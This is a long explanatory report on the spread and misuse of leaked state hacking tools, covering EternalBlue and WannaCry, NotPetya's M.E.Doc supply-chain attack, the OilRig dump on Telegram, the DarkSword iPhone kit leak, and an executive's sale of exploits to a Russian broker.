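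Any one victim could have avoided WannaCry by updating on time. But two months after any Windows patch is released, many machines still lack it, and whoever publishes an exploit can count on that. The delay explains why particular hospitals suffered, but it does little to excuse those who published or used the exploit. In July 2026 the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies use AI to find and patch flaws faster, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Releasing patches faster would not have helped most of the NHS's infected machines, which already had one available.

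### Other uses of the published tools

Others had begun using the tools well before WannaCry. Because the DoublePulsar implant responds when someone checks for it, researchers could scan the internet and count infected computers. Their estimates rose from about 10,000 a week after the dump to more than 200,000 within a few weeks. Anyone who knew the implant's three commands could access those computers.

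The security company Proofpoint found that a program called Adylkuzz had been spreading through EternalBlue and DoublePulsar since at least 2 May, ten days before WannaCry. It used victims' computers to generate the cryptocurrency Monero, and the owners might notice only that their machines had become slow. Adylkuzz also blocked the route it had used to get in, to keep out competing malware. Proofpoint thought this might have protected some computers from WannaCry.

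Later in May a researcher's decoy machine caught EternalRocks, a worm that combined seven of the NSA's tools. It had no kill switch, but it carried no ransomware and did little except spread. In June the makers of NotPetya used EternalBlue, and by September criminals who stole from online bank accounts were using it too. Blake Darché, a former NSA analyst, told CyberScoop that he expected spies and criminals to use it "for years to come". Millions of computers were still vulnerable in late 2018.

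People also blamed EternalBlue too readily because it was so well known. In May 2019 The New York Times reported that it had played a part in a ransomware attack that paralysed the city government of Baltimore. Nicole Perlroth, one of the reporters, acknowledged in a book two years later that the ransomware had not spread through EternalBlue.

### Whether the NSA should have told Microsoft earlier

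Two days after the outbreak, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, published *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017). He accepted that Microsoft had the first responsibility for its products and that customers had to install updates. But he blamed governments for stockpiling vulnerabilities, and compared the theft to the US military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen". Smith wanted an international agreement that would require governments to report flaws to software makers instead of keeping, selling or using them. Alex Abdo of Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute thought Microsoft was shifting the blame for its own faulty product.

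The NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years. Former employees said some officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough that they should tell Microsoft. One of them warned that an adversary who obtained the exploit could threaten the entire Defense Department, but another called the intelligence it produced "unreal". Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the agency's deputy director, argued that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament".

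When a reporter asked Bossert in December how much the NSA was to blame, he answered, "No, not at all." He said that the government disclosed almost 90 percent of the vulnerabilities it found, and that the North Koreans "took a vulnerability, modified it into a weapon". The claim about the North Koreans is misleading, because the NSA had already built the exploit, and WannaCry's makers mainly had to add the ransomware and the means of spreading. The 90 percent figure is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it counts every flaw equally, while those most valuable to a spy agency tend to be in widely used software, where a leak would do the most harm.

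A patch in 2012 or 2013 would have protected far more computers by May 2017, since few organisations take four years to update, but the NSA would have lost years of intelligence whose value outsiders can't judge. It would have lost much less by reporting the flaw in August 2016, when the Shadow Brokers first appeared. A former senior official told The Washington Post that the exploits had lost some of their intelligence value by then, and that the administration decided the NSA should warn the companies affected. Even so, the patch came seven months later. If Microsoft had released it in the autumn, hospitals would have had about half a year to install it. Some would still have been late, but the worm would have infected fewer machines.

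The US government uses a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret. Schneier complained in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* (Schneier on Security) that outsiders did not know whether every flaw went through the process or whether officials ever reconsidered the ones they kept. In November 2017 the White House published the rules. A board drawn from several departments considers how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much damage they could do with it. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, police work and military operations. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must review that decision every year. The rules allow exceptions, for example when an agency has promised a foreign partner to keep the flaw secret.

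The yearly reviews sometimes change the outcome. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten it had first considered in earlier years. But the office did not know how many of the 39 the makers had patched. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* notes that the document omits how many flaws the board considered and how many it kept secret. Without those numbers, nobody outside the government can check the 90 percent claim or tell how many exploits like EternalBlue a thief might find today.

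## The NotPetya attack of June 2017

On 27 June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry, another worm destroyed data on computers across Ukraine and at companies around the world. Researchers called it NotPetya because it resembled Petya, a piece of criminal ransomware from 2016. It used two of the NSA exploits that the Shadow Brokers had published in April, but it also spread with stolen passwords, and the Russian military hackers accused of making it had separate access to thousands of Ukrainian companies. The leak was therefore only partly responsible for the damage, which the White House estimated at more than $10 billion, although people often attribute it to the leak.

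### An accounting update

M.E.Doc is a Ukrainian accounting program that companies use to deal with the tax authorities. About 80 percent of Ukrainian businesses had it in 2017, according to *The MeDoc Connection* (2017) by Talos, the security research group of the network equipment maker Cisco. The attackers broke into the network of M.E.Doc's maker and hid a backdoor, code that gave them secret access, in the program's updates. *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017), by the Slovak security company ESET, identifies the backdoor in updates of 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. Once customers installed these updates, the attackers could run any program on their computers. The backdoor also sent back each company's official registration number, so the attackers could tell exactly whose computer they had reached.

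On the morning of 27 June the attackers logged in to the update server with an administrator's stolen password and redirected its traffic to their own machine for three hours and twenty minutes. Cisco Talos saw no new organisation infected before or after that period. NotPetya mostly stayed within networks that had some link to Ukraine, whereas WannaCry had searched the internet for vulnerable machines. ESET's *TeleBots are back* (2017) traced infections in other countries to companies with private network connections to Ukrainian branches or business partners. The Danish shipping company Maersk was infected through a single computer in Odessa, on which a finance executive had asked for M.E.Doc to be installed, according to WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018).

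### Passwords and exploits

Once inside a network, NotPetya had two ways of reaching other computers. One was to steal the passwords of logged-in users, which Windows kept in memory. A French researcher, Benjamin Delpy, had released a tool called Mimikatz in 2011 to demonstrate this weakness, and NotPetya carried a similar tool. NotPetya used the passwords from an infected machine to log in to others, copied itself to them and started the copies with ordinary Windows administration tools. Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) points out that people often have administrator rights on several machines, so one stolen password could give access to many.

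The other way was to use EternalBlue, the exploit behind WannaCry, and EternalRomance, which attacked another flaw in the same file-sharing part of Windows. Neither worked on a computer with Microsoft's patch of 14 March. NotPetya also skipped the exploits if it found certain other programs running, and could then use only passwords.

The patch did not stop the malware from logging in with a valid password. Delpy told WIRED that the malware could infect unpatched computers and then "grab the passwords from those computers to infect other computers that are patched". So a company that had updated nearly all its machines could still lose most of them.

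### A wiper posing as ransomware

NotPetya restarted each computer, showed a fake disk-repair message while it encrypted the data, and then demanded $300 in bitcoin. ESET found that paying was useless because the attackers had no means of supplying a working key, and the ransom screen did not accept some of the characters in the keys NotPetya generated. Matt Suiche, a security researcher, concluded in *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware* (2017) that its purpose was to destroy data.

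F-Secure disagreed at first. Its *NotPetya is Full of Bugs and Questions* described almost complete ransomware, written in a hurry and tested so little that it could infect the same machine twice. F-Secure's researchers later found that the encryption of individual files could in principle be reversed if the malware's author supplied the right key, but that would not have repaired the damage to the part of the disk a computer needs to start.

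The attackers' history also suggests that they meant to destroy data. ESET linked NotPetya to a group it called TeleBots, which had used a wiper against Ukrainian targets in December 2016. The wiper's first version only overwrote files. The second added a ransom demand of 222 bitcoin, then about $250,000, which looks more like a disguise than a serious attempt to get paid. NotPetya may well have been both badly tested and intended to destroy data.

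### What it cost

Ukrainian police confirmed that NotPetya had affected more than 2,000 companies in the country. According to WIRED, it hit more than 22 Ukrainian banks, six power companies, at least four hospitals in Kyiv and nearly every central government agency. A senior Ukrainian official told the magazine that the attack had wiped 10 percent of all computers in Ukraine, but Microsoft's data showed fewer than 20,000 infected machines worldwide, according to Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak*. Microsoft could count only machines that reported to it, so its figure is probably too low. The official's figure looks like a rough guess.

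NotPetya did more damage than WannaCry, even by the highest estimates of WannaCry's cost, although it probably infected far fewer computers. It took down whole company networks, including some that many other businesses depended on. Maersk's ships made up close to a fifth of the world's sea freight capacity, and 17 of its 76 port terminals stopped working. In New Jersey, trucks queued for miles outside a terminal because its gate could no longer check them in.

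The total of more than $10 billion comes from a White House assessment, which Bossert, the homeland security adviser, confirmed to WIRED. The magazine reported costs of at least $100 million each for Maersk, the drug company Merck, FedEx's subsidiary TNT Express, the building materials group Saint-Gobain, the food company Mondelēz and the consumer goods maker Reckitt Benckiser. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) puts the combined losses of TNT Express, a large US drug manufacturer and the Heritage Valley hospital group in Pennsylvania at nearly $1 billion. If the drug manufacturer was Merck, these figures account for only about $1.4 billion in losses. They are minimums, so the real total could be much higher, but they are not enough to reconstruct the White House figure.

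The attack also disrupted medical care at Heritage Valley, which lost its computer systems for cardiology, radiology and surgery for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month. Staff at its two hospitals and dozens of other sites could not see patients' histories or laboratory records.

Companies that NotPetya never infected also lost money. *Pirates without borders*, by the Federal Reserve economists Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023), measured the change in profits separately for firms that the attack hit directly and for their customers. The disruption to customers amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more, as one would expect if the losses came from missing deliveries. Many customers got through the disruption by spending their cash reserves and drawing on bank credit lines, and the attack left lasting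 changes in who bought from whom.

Maersk's customers, for example, had to find last-minute space on other ships, pay for air freight or risk stopping a factory for lack of parts. The fourfold figure refers to profits, so it would be wrong to multiply the $10 billion by four. It is also unclear how much of the customers' losses the White House had already included.

### The attribution to Russia

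In February 2018 the American and British governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’* (Meyer, 2018) called this an unusual step. Sophos (2018), a British security company, objected that the governments had offered no technical evidence beyond the fact that the attack seemed to be aimed at Ukraine, which made it easy for Russia to dismiss the charge as "Russiaphobia".

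ESET had already published some technical evidence three days after the attack. NotPetya looked for nearly the same types of file as the wiper the TeleBots group used in 2016, and the group seemed to have used M.E.Doc's update server to deliver one of its own backdoors. ESET also connected TeleBots to the hackers behind the Ukrainian power cuts of December 2015.

On 15 October 2020 a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Prosecutors accused four of them of writing parts of NotPetya, and the group of causing blackouts in Ukraine and attacking the computer systems of the 2018 Winter Olympics. An indictment is only an accusation, but this one named the officers and described what each had allegedly done, and it matched what ESET had concluded from the code three years earlier.

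It is less certain whether the GRU meant to hit foreign companies. ESET thought the attackers had underestimated how far NotPetya would spread. Roel Schouwenberg, a security researcher, argued in VICE's *NotPetya Ushered In a New Era of Malware* that they must have known foreign firms used M.E.Doc and may have wanted to punish companies for doing business in Ukraine. The registration numbers support the first part of his argument, since the attackers could use them to look up whom they were about to infect, but they do not show that the attackers expected ports from Los Angeles to Mumbai to shut down.

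### How much the published exploits added

The attackers had already spread malware without the NSA's exploits. On 18 May 2017, almost five weeks after the dump, they sent ransomware called XData through M.E.Doc. It spread inside company networks using only stolen passwords and an administration tool, both of which NotPetya later used. XData did little damage. ESET suggested that a clean M.E.Doc update released the day before had removed the backdoor from most customers' computers before the attackers could use it, so the lack of exploits was probably not the reason.

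An experiment in a real company also suggests that NotPetya spread mainly by using passwords it found. Brough's *EternalGlue revisited* describes a harmless imitation of NotPetya that the security firm NCC Group built for a client. The testers started it on one machine, in an isolated part of the network, with few access rights. It used exploits to take over three unpatched machines, and within ten minutes it had spread through the department with the passwords it found. After 45 minutes it had reached all 107 computers. In a second test, on the client's main network, it took half an hour to get into an unpatched computer in Switzerland. It later took over more than 200 machines in 15 minutes.

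Nguyen, Alain and colleagues, in *How Fast Does Malware Leveraging EternalBlue Propagate*, got the opposite result. They released the real NotPetya in a laboratory network of 50 virtual computers running Windows 7. It infected all of them in about 24 minutes, entirely through EternalBlue, and every attempt to log in with passwords failed. But none of them had Microsoft's patch, and they were newly made copies with no staff using them, so there was probably no administrator's password in memory that would work on the others. The experiment shows what the exploit could do in a completely unpatched network. Few large companies had such a network by late June, since the patch was three months old and WannaCry had prompted many organisations to install it.

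The same experiment suggests that passwords mattered more than the exploits in Ukraine. In the laboratory, NotPetya spent more than 20 minutes scanning the network and waiting before it used EternalBlue on a second machine. But ISSP, a Ukrainian security company, told WIRED that NotPetya had brought down a large bank's network in 45 seconds. If it behaved as it did in the laboratory, the exploits could hardly have worked so fast, though the 45 seconds may cover only the last stage of the attack. At another bank, Oschadbank, the surviving logs showed that the worm had obtained an administrator's password. It locked about 90 percent of that bank's thousands of computers.

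People with different interests largely agreed that NotPetya did not depend much on the leaked NSA exploits. Richard Ledgett, the former NSA deputy director, wrote in *No, the U.S. Government Should Not Disclose All Vulnerabilities in Its Possession* (2017) that the main damage came from stolen passwords and that the attackers would have found other tools if they had lacked the leaked ones. He was defending his old agency, so his word alone would be weak evidence. But emptywheel's *Rick Ledgett's Straw Malware* (2017), a hostile reply, accepted that the NSA component was "largely a shiny object". F-Secure thought the leaked exploits mattered much less than they had for WannaCry, and Schouwenberg thought NotPetya would have done about as well without EternalBlue.

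Schouwenberg may overstate his case. In both of NCC Group's tests, the imitation worm needed an unpatched machine to get the access rights it used to collect passwords. An exploit that infects only three of 107 computers may still be what allows the worm to infect the other 104. NotPetya may also have spread somewhat between companies. eSentire's *A Closer Look at Petya's/NotPetya's Network Spreading Code* notes that NotPetya could attack outside computers to which an infected machine was connected, and that exploits were more likely than stolen passwords to work there. Cisco Talos found that new infections stopped when the update server returned to normal, which suggests that such spread was rare.

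The evidence therefore suggests that the Shadow Brokers' publication accounts for a minor share of the $10 billion loss, probably well under half, mostly at companies where NotPetya got its first useful password from an unpatched machine. A precise figure is impossible. NotPetya erased the event logs on the machines it infected and then made most of those machines unreadable, destroying much of the evidence of how it had reached them. Companies reported what the attack cost them, not which method infected which computers. Even with complete logs, there would be no correct way to divide the loss between an exploit and a password where the worm needed both to get through a network.

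### Whether the authors had the exploits early

If the GRU had the NSA's exploits before the Shadow Brokers published them, even that minor share would be too high. Andy Patel of F-Secure raised this possibility a few days after the attack. Some components of NotPetya's spreading module were dated February 2017, two months before the exploits were published, and Patel wrote that the module was "probably already in development" then. A colleague added that NotPetya's developers had integrated the exploits closely with the rest of the code and tested them, which would have taken time.

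But Patel added a footnote that removes most of the support for this theory, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NotPetya Development May Have Started Before EternalBlue* (2017) reports. The February dates belonged to programs that the module delivered, so they don't show when the developers added the exploits. The exploit code was in NotPetya's main file, which dated from June. Ars Technica's *No evidence NotPetya developers obtained NSA exploits weeks before their public leak* (2017) rejects the theory in its headline. The developers had ten weeks between the dump and the attack, and WannaCry's makers had needed only four to use EternalBlue.

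The absence of the exploits from XData, the ransomware the attackers released in May, is another reason for doubt. If the attackers had been working with the exploits since February, one would expect them to have used them in XData, since doing so would no longer have revealed a secret. They might, however, have been saving them for a bigger attack. Early access would have connected the Shadow Brokers to Russia, but these dates don't support such a link.

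The first M.E.Doc backdoor went out on 14 April, the same day the Shadow Brokers published the Windows exploits. The attackers must have broken into M.E.Doc's network and studied its code before then, so they were preparing some operation against its customers whether or not anyone published the NSA's tools.

### What a state gained from published tools

The GRU already had skilled programmers, a way into most Ukrainian businesses and a working method of spreading with passwords. The published exploits made its attack somewhat stronger, with almost no extra effort and without using up any of its secret exploits. The criminals who put Hacking Team's Flash exploits into their kits, or used EternalBlue to install Adylkuzz, gained much more from publication, because they relied on the exploits to break in. Although WannaCry's makers apparently worked for North Korea, their gain was closer to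 that of these criminals, because they had been breaking into networks one at a time until they adopted EternalBlue.

A published exploit is also weak evidence of who is using it, because anyone can download it. Schouwenberg suspected that the GRU included EternalBlue partly so that reporters would write about the NSA's failure instead of Russia's attack. He admitted that he could not prove this, and the exploit's usefulness on unpatched machines is enough to explain its inclusion. But much of the coverage did focus on the NSA, and the American government spent the following weeks defending its handling of vulnerabilities.

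Once investigators found the backdoor in M.E.Doc, the GRU lost its access to the companies that used the software. That access was more valuable than an exploit, and the GRU could have kept it for spying. Cisco Talos inferred from so large a sacrifice that the attackers probably had, or could easily get, another way into the networks they cared about most.

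## Iranian tools on Telegram in 2019 and an iPhone hacking kit on GitHub in 2026

In March 2019 somebody using the name Lab Dookhtegan began publishing an Iranian spying group's hacking tools on the messaging service Telegram. The files also named people who allegedly worked for Iran's Ministry of Intelligence. As in the earlier dumps, somebody had set out to expose an agency's secrets. In 2026 DarkSword, a kit for hacking iPhones, appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It probably became public because one of its users left the code where outsiders could copy it, so nobody had to steal it from its makers.

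### What Lab Dookhtegan published

Security companies call the Iranian group OilRig or APT34. Since at least 2014, it has attacked governments, banks, and energy, telecoms and chemical companies in the Middle East, according to SecurityWeek. Specialists believe the Iranian government backs it.

Unit 42's *Behind the Scenes with OilRig* traces the leak to mid-March 2019, when an account on Twitter and several hacking forums claimed to have the group's internal data and posted screenshots, a script and a password-protected archive. An account using the name Dookhtegan soon made the same claim, and on 26 March files began to appear on Telegram.

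Cyware counted six tools in the dump, all with their source code. Unit 42 found backdoors, the server software that controlled them, and scripts for DNS hijacking, which sends people who type a website's correct address to a computer the attackers control. The dump also gave the addresses of web shells, scripts hidden on a hacked web server that let an intruder send it commands. Chronicle, a security company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, judged the data genuine. The dump included stolen logins too, with 13,000 passwords from 98 organisations according to a news headline collected in the forum thread *Source code of Iranian cyber-espionage tools leaked on Telegram* (guest, 2019).

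The passwords and web shell addresses put OilRig's victims in new danger, because anyone who read the channel could try them. Many victims probably didn't know, since the leak attracted little attention for about three weeks. A patch couldn't fix this, so each organisation had to find out that it was in the files, change its passwords and remove the web shells from its servers.

The tools were less useful to other attackers than the NSA's. The technology site ZDNet, quoted by the blogger Dissent (2019), found them "nowhere near as sophisticated", though still dangerous. Most helped an attacker control or exploit a system after getting in, and the dump had no known equivalent of EternalBlue. No outbreak followed, and it is unclear how much other attackers used the code.

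OilRig kept operating after the dump. Security companies could now study both its implants and the software behind them, which gave the group good reason to replace its tools. A few months later, the source code of another OilRig tool appeared online, according to SecurityWeek's *Source Code of New Iran-Linked Hacking Tool Posted Online*. In May 2026, ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, listed a new OilRig campaign among current threats. The group was using social unrest as bait in phishing, which means tricking people into opening a harmful file or giving away a password. OilRig could still get in by deceiving people, however much of its code it had rewritten, and a leak of its tools does little to stop that.

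### A dump aimed at Iran's intelligence ministry

The posters said they were exposing tools that "the ruthless Iranian Ministry of Intelligence" had used against Iran's neighbours. They hoped other Iranians would help show the "regime's real ugly face", according to SC Magazine. They also published the names, addresses, photos and phone numbers of people they identified as ministry staff.

This material fits the stated aim well. The Shadow Brokers had spent almost a year asking for money, but Lab Dookhtegan gave the files away on Telegram. It also published personal details that were mainly useful for harming the ministry and its staff. Those details may have hurt the ministry more than the code did, because a backdoor is easier to replace than an experienced officer whose name and photo are public.

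The posters' identities are less clear. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian Espionage Group's Hacking Tools Posted on Telegram* reports that one of them told ZDNet they had worked on DNSpionage, an OilRig campaign. Packt Hub reported that ZDNet thought the person might instead belong to a foreign intelligence agency. A disgruntled employee would have had access to the code and known colleagues' names, but a spy service that had broken into the group's computers could have copied the same files. OilRig had attacked governments across the region, so several states had a motive. Posing as an insider would also have made the ministry suspect its own staff.

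A foreign service that published the files would have alerted the ministry to the breach and given up its access to OilRig's systems. Russia, if it was behind the Shadow Brokers, would similarly have given up secret use of the NSA's tools. An insider who had left the group, or a service that had already lost its access, had much less to lose.

### Who used DarkSword before the leak

On 18 March 2026 Google and two mobile security companies, iVerify and Lookout, published coordinated reports on DarkSword. The kit could infect an iPhone when its owner opened a particular web page. Hidden code on the page checked the phone's version of iOS, Apple's operating system, then used a series of exploits to take control of the browser, break through the barriers between it and the rest of the phone, and take over the core of the system. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword*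 (2026) counted six vulnerabilities in the chain, three of which attackers had used as zero-days.

Google found several separate users of the kit, and thought there were probably more.

| First seen | User | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Early November 2025 | An unidentified group that Google calls UNC6748 | People in Saudi Arabia, through a fake Snapchat site |
| Late November 2025 | A customer of PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company | People in Turkey |
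| December 2025 | UNC6353, a suspected Russian spying group | Visitors to hacked Ukrainian websites |
| January 2026 | Another PARS Defense customer | People in Malaysia |

Each user had adapted the same basic code, which Google attributed to the kit's unknown developers, but the implants differed. The one in Ukraine copied messages, passwords, location history and cryptocurrency wallet data, but did not stay on the phone. *Mobile malware warning from Ukrainian researchers includes iPhone exploit kit* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Lookout described the attacks as "hit-and-run" because the malware could take data within minutes and then remove its traces.

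Researchers found the Ukrainian attacks because UNC6353 had been careless. The group had earlier used another iPhone kit, Coruna, and iVerify (2026) noticed a suspicious address on the servers used for that kit. Claims Journal's *Researchers Uncover iPhone Spyware Capable of Penetrating Millions of Devices* (2026) reported that dozens of Ukrainian websites delivered the malware. They included a regional news outlet that covered the war, a local court and a site with a Ukrainian government address.

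### From an attack server to GitHub

An attacker who uses an exploit over the web has to send it to the victim's device, where someone else may be able to save a copy. This was unusually easy with DarkSword because its developers wrote all of it in JavaScript, the language of ordinary web pages, which arrives as readable text. According to Google, using JavaScript meant they didn't have to defeat Apple's protections against unapproved binary code, the machine-readable form of most programs. It also let anyone who obtained the files study and change them without first reconstructing the source code.

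The users could have made copying harder. PARS Defense scrambled some of the code and encrypted the exploits on their way to the phone. iVerify found that UNC6353 left everything readable and "easily accessible", including the developers' instructions in English. A Russian comment in the group's code suggests that its programmers did not know whether one step was still necessary. iVerify concluded that the developers and the Russian operators were probably different people. It thought the operators might not have feared detection, might have had plenty of other exploits, or might not have understood the value of this one.

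Within a week of the three reports, somebody posted a version of the kit on GitHub. Nobody has publicly identified that person. Tom's Guide's *'Darksword' exploit just went global* reported that the leaker appeared to have captured the attack in use, an inference the code supports. *What Is DarkSword?*, a study by the internet-scanning company Censys, found that the leaked source contained Russian comments. A page from the copies it examined also loaded code from a web address that, according to Google, UNC6353 had used in Ukraine. A copy taken from the developers would probably contain neither. A member of the Russian group could have leaked the same files, but outsiders could also reach them, so the leaker need not have been an insider.

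The evidence for this kind of careless loss is much better here than for Snowden's theory about a forgotten NSA staging server. DarkSword's developers may have guarded their own network perfectly and still lost control of the kit, because at least one user left it unprotected. Whoever chose to put the files on GitHub did not need to break into a company, betray an employer or know who had made the tool. A developer with more customers is more likely to have one this careless.

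The posting also helped some defenders. In *Three lessons from DarkSword*, an analysis for the device-management company Jamf, Pazukhin and Avraham (2026) called it a chance to study the full source code of such a kit, which is almost never available outside governments and spyware companies. But Google had already analysed the whole chain and reported its vulnerabilities, so the leak was not needed to get them fixed.

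### The phones at risk and Apple's response

iVerify estimated that up to 270 million devices were still running the versions of iOS that the Ukrainian attacks could infect. TechRepublic's *New Apple Hack* gives a range of 221 to 270 million, or 14.2 to 17.3 percent of all iPhones. These figures count phones an attacker could have infected, not actual infections. iVerify's figure also leaves out iOS 18.7, which some of the kit's other users could attack.

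By the time the kit reached GitHub, it no longer contained any zero-days. Google had reported the flaws in late 2025, and Apple had fixed them in stages, finishing with iOS 26.3. But many iPhone owners had stayed on iOS 18. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of iVerify, told CyberScoop that some disliked iOS 26's new interface or were wary of its AI features. Apple usually required people to upgrade if their phones could run the new system.

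On 1 April, Apple offered an update released on 24 March to more devices. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7* (2026) explains that the company did this because of DarkSword, so that people with automatic updates could stay on iOS 18 and still get the protection. Help Net Security's *DarkSword exploit forces Apple to loosen its patching policy* called this a shift in the company's long-standing approach. The change came two weeks after the research reports and about a week after the leak, so it is hard to tell which prompted it.

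Specialists disagreed about how much the leak mattered. Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future feared that it would "democratize" iPhone hacking, which had been so expensive that mostly governments did it. Adam Boynton of Jamf instead concluded that "Apple's security model works", since phones with the latest software were safe. Both can be right, because the leak endangered almost only people who had not updated their phones.

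### Attacks after the leak

A second Russian group began using DarkSword within days. On 26 March the security company Proofpoint saw emails that imitated invitations from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. SecurityWeek's *Russian APT Star Blizzard Adopts DarkSword iOS Exploit Kit* reports that Proofpoint attributed them to Star Blizzard, a group linked to Russia's FSB security service. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the recipients worked in government, finance, law, universities and think tanks, and included the Russian opposition politician Leonid Volkov. Star Blizzard, also known as Callisto, had used Hacking Team's leaked spyware years earlier.

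Proofpoint had never seen Star Blizzard attack Apple devices before, and its activity did not overlap with UNC6353's, according to Security Affairs' *Russia-linked APT TA446 uses DarkSword exploit to target iPhone users*. The leak therefore probably gave the group a new ability. Proofpoint found most of the kit's components on one of the group's domains, but not the ones that break out of the browser, and it did not see the kit reach anyone's phone. The emails are good evidence that Star Blizzard tried to use DarkSword, but weak evidence that it succeeded.

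By 30 July Censys had found at least seven, and probably eight, unrelated operators running the kit. Some of them may have had it before the leak. Its scans found 27 servers and 180 websites with traces of DarkSword. One operator, apparently Chinese-speaking, ran well over a hundred of the sites, many of them behind a fake sign-in page for Amazon's cloud service. In an April scan of 100 sites, the parts of the kit that steal data were identical wherever they appeared, while the part that loads the exploits existed in 14 versions. The operators had mostly copied the leaked code and changed only what they needed to. Of those 100 sites, 49 served none of the kit's known core files, so the number of sites overstates how many could infect a phone.

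Attacks continued into the autumn. In August iVerify examined a bank employee's infected iPhone and found an improved implant, which it named P7 (Schwarzenbach, 2026, *Gefahr für iPhones*). P7 could steal saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallet data and receive remote commands (Jungco, 2026, *New DarkSword iPhone Variant Steals Keychain, Wallet Data*). It relied on the same vulnerabilities as before, which Apple had fixed months earlier. That someone still improved the malware suggests that many phones lacked the patches. On 1 October, *Fake iPhone Duo Preorders Launch DarkSword Exploit Attempts* (Abdullahi, 2026) described a page that claimed to sell a new iPhone and tried to infect visitors whose phones were out of date.

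A Ukrainian government report in late September also listed DarkSword among the tools used against Ukrainians, but the known victims there date from before the leak. Few individual victims of the leaked copy are publicly known anywhere. DarkSword is not a worm, so attackers have to lure each person to a web page, and nothing on the scale of WannaCry has followed. The known cases are probably a small fraction of the total, because the original implant deletes its traces and few people have their phones examined by specialists.

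## Stolen tools that were sold or used in secret

Hacking tools made for governments have also spread without being published online. An executive at an American contractor sold eight exploit components to a Russian broker. An iPhone hacking kit called Coruna was found in use by a surveillance company's customer, then by suspected Russian spies and then by Chinese criminals. Two Chinese groups used NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. An employee of the Israeli spyware company NSO Group tried to sell its software.

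| Case | Earliest known theft or use | How it came to light | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Williams | April 2022 | In October 2024 the FBI told his company that a foreign broker had some of its code. | Two and a half years |
| Coruna | February 2025 | Google and iVerify published reports in March 2026. | At least a year |
| Buckeye | March 2016 | Symantec reported in May 2019 that the group had used NSA tools. | Three years |
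| Jian | 2015 at the latest | In February 2021 Check Point matched it to an exploit in the Shadow Brokers' files. | About six years |
| NSO employee | Spring 2018 | A possible buyer warned NSO. | A few weeks |

These are only the cases that somebody discovered, and secret sale and use are probably more common than this short list suggests.

### An executive and a Russian broker

Peter Williams worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before he joined one of the firms that became Trenchant, the part of the defence contractor L3Harris that finds zero-days and builds exploits. Trenchant sells to the US government and its close allies. In April 2022 Williams opened an email account under the name John Taylor and offered an exploit to Operation Zero, a Russian broker, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025). Operation Zero says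 it resells exploits to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government.

Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet. Williams had full access to the network, so he copied the code he wanted onto a portable hard drive. On his own computer, he removed anything that pointed to him or the company, then sent the code to Russia in encrypted form. It is unclear whether Operation Zero knew who he was.

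Williams signed a separate contract for each tool. The first was for about $240,000, and one in December 2023 was for $2 million, in line with prices Operation Zero had advertised that September. The broker paid part of the price after checking that the code worked, and promised more if the code kept working or Williams updated it. One contract included at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. These terms meant the broker did not have to rely on an anonymous seller's word that an exploit would last, and they gave Williams a reason to keep each tool secret long after he had delivered it.

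The contracts were worth up to $4 million in total, and Williams received $1.3 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The Shadow Brokers had a much larger collection but had received only about $8,000 after five months of public offers.

Prosecutors said Williams chose Operation Zero because it paid the highest prices on the open market. He earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the same years, and they argued that he simply wanted a more luxurious life. His lawyer blamed depression, exhaustion and money troubles, and said Williams had sold only the tools he thought "least likely to create harm", according to Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Neither side suggested he had a political motive.

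### How Williams was able to continue

Trenchant received the FBI's warning in October 2024, the month Williams became its general manager. The company confirmed that a foreign broker was selling a component of one of its products. Williams oversaw the company's inquiry, which found no sign that outsiders had broken into the network. In February 2025 he suspended a developer in London, whom the company later fired. Colleagues told the developer that the company suspected him of leaking exploits for the Chrome browser. He denied it, saying he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to those for Chrome.

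Williams kept selling tools while the FBI investigated. In June 2025 he sold an eighth tool for $500,000 and delivered it days before he met with agents. When they discussed how somebody might steal code from the isolated network, he described an insider copying it to a portable device, which was what he had done. Agents confronted him with their evidence on 6 August, and he confessed.

Williams also admitted that he had recognised some of his code in use by a South Korean broker and had afterwards sold Operation Zero at least one more tool. According to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026), the US Treasury said that Operation Zero had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user" but did not identify that user.

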